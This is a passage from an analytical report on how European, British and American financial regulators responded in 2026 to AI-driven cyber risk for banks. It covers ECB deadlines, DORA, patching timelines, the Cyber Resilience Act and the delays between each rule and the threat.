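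In mid-November, financial watchdogs advised banks and insurers to make their boards responsible for cyber security (Shepherd (2026), in *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*). Six months earlier, the British authorities had asked boards to understand the risk, and DORA already makes management responsible for it. On 3 December, Clancy (2026) reported in *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* that European authorities were hearing calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action against large technology companies that patch too slowly.

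### American regulators after the April meeting

The United States warned its banks first but was slower to set them a deadline. Pape (2026) notes in *ECB tells banks* that the ECB's demand also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citigroup and Morgan Stanley, and calls it a preview of what American regulators might eventually demand. So in July these banks had a deadline from the ECB and apparently none from American regulators. By October, both American and European regulators were looking harder at banks' use of AI, their suppliers and their ability to recover from an attack, according to IBTimes UK's *Regulators Ramp up Scrutiny on Banks* (2026).

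The federal government took two binding actions in June, but neither required banks to repair anything. CISA's new patching deadlines apply to civilian agencies, and the export order only restricted access to Anthropic's models. One federally funded project is spending more than $40 million, but on tools for hospital equipment. Hospitals are a reasonable priority because large banks such as JPMorgan can afford their own repairs. The smallest banks can't, and they have a weaker claim on public money than hospitals do.

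Bloomberg notes that in recent years regulators had already made American banks hold capital against losses from cyber attacks and other operational failures. Capital helps a bank survive an attack, but customers still can't use their accounts while its systems are down.

### New duties or reminders of old ones

The response was unusually fast. Officials met American bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, and the ECB made its demand 91 days later, 52 days before the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared. By comparison, the US Treasury issued its alert about deepfakes nine months after OnlyFake was exposed.

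However, the plans were due 64 days after those weights appeared. Even if a written plan counted as a defence, its response delay R would be about +2 months, and the planned repairs will come later.

The sceptics are mostly right about the content. The British authorities said they were adding nothing new, and Buch wrote that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks", only faster and larger versions of old ones. Much of her list, such as tested backups, accurate records of equipment and logins that need more than a password, would have been good advice in 2015. If DORA is the real defence, it came 19 months before exploitation became cheap, so R is −19.

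But DORA had been in force for well over a year when the ECB reported weaknesses at nearly every bank. Europe's problem was therefore mainly that banks had not fully carried out the existing rules. Another law with the same requirements would have taken years and changed little, whereas a letter with a deadline could at least get banks to move money and staff within months. The postponed questionnaire and the demand for funded plans were new, and they directly addressed the shortage of engineers.

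Whether this was enough depends on how the ECB responds to a weak plan. Some banks had left findings from earlier inspections and a stress test unresolved, so there is little reason to expect another request to work without penalties. The ECB could also collect patching times from every bank and publish the median without naming any of them. That would show within a year whether European banks had cut patching times from weeks to days, as Reuters described at a few American banks.

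Software suppliers are harder for bank supervisors to influence, and a bank cannot install a patch until its supplier releases one. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of hardware and software to deal with flaws throughout a product's life, but the ESRB notes that it will not apply in full until December 2027. R for that duty is +16 months. Until then, banks can press their suppliers through contracts, which works better for a large bank such as HSBC than for a local savings bank.
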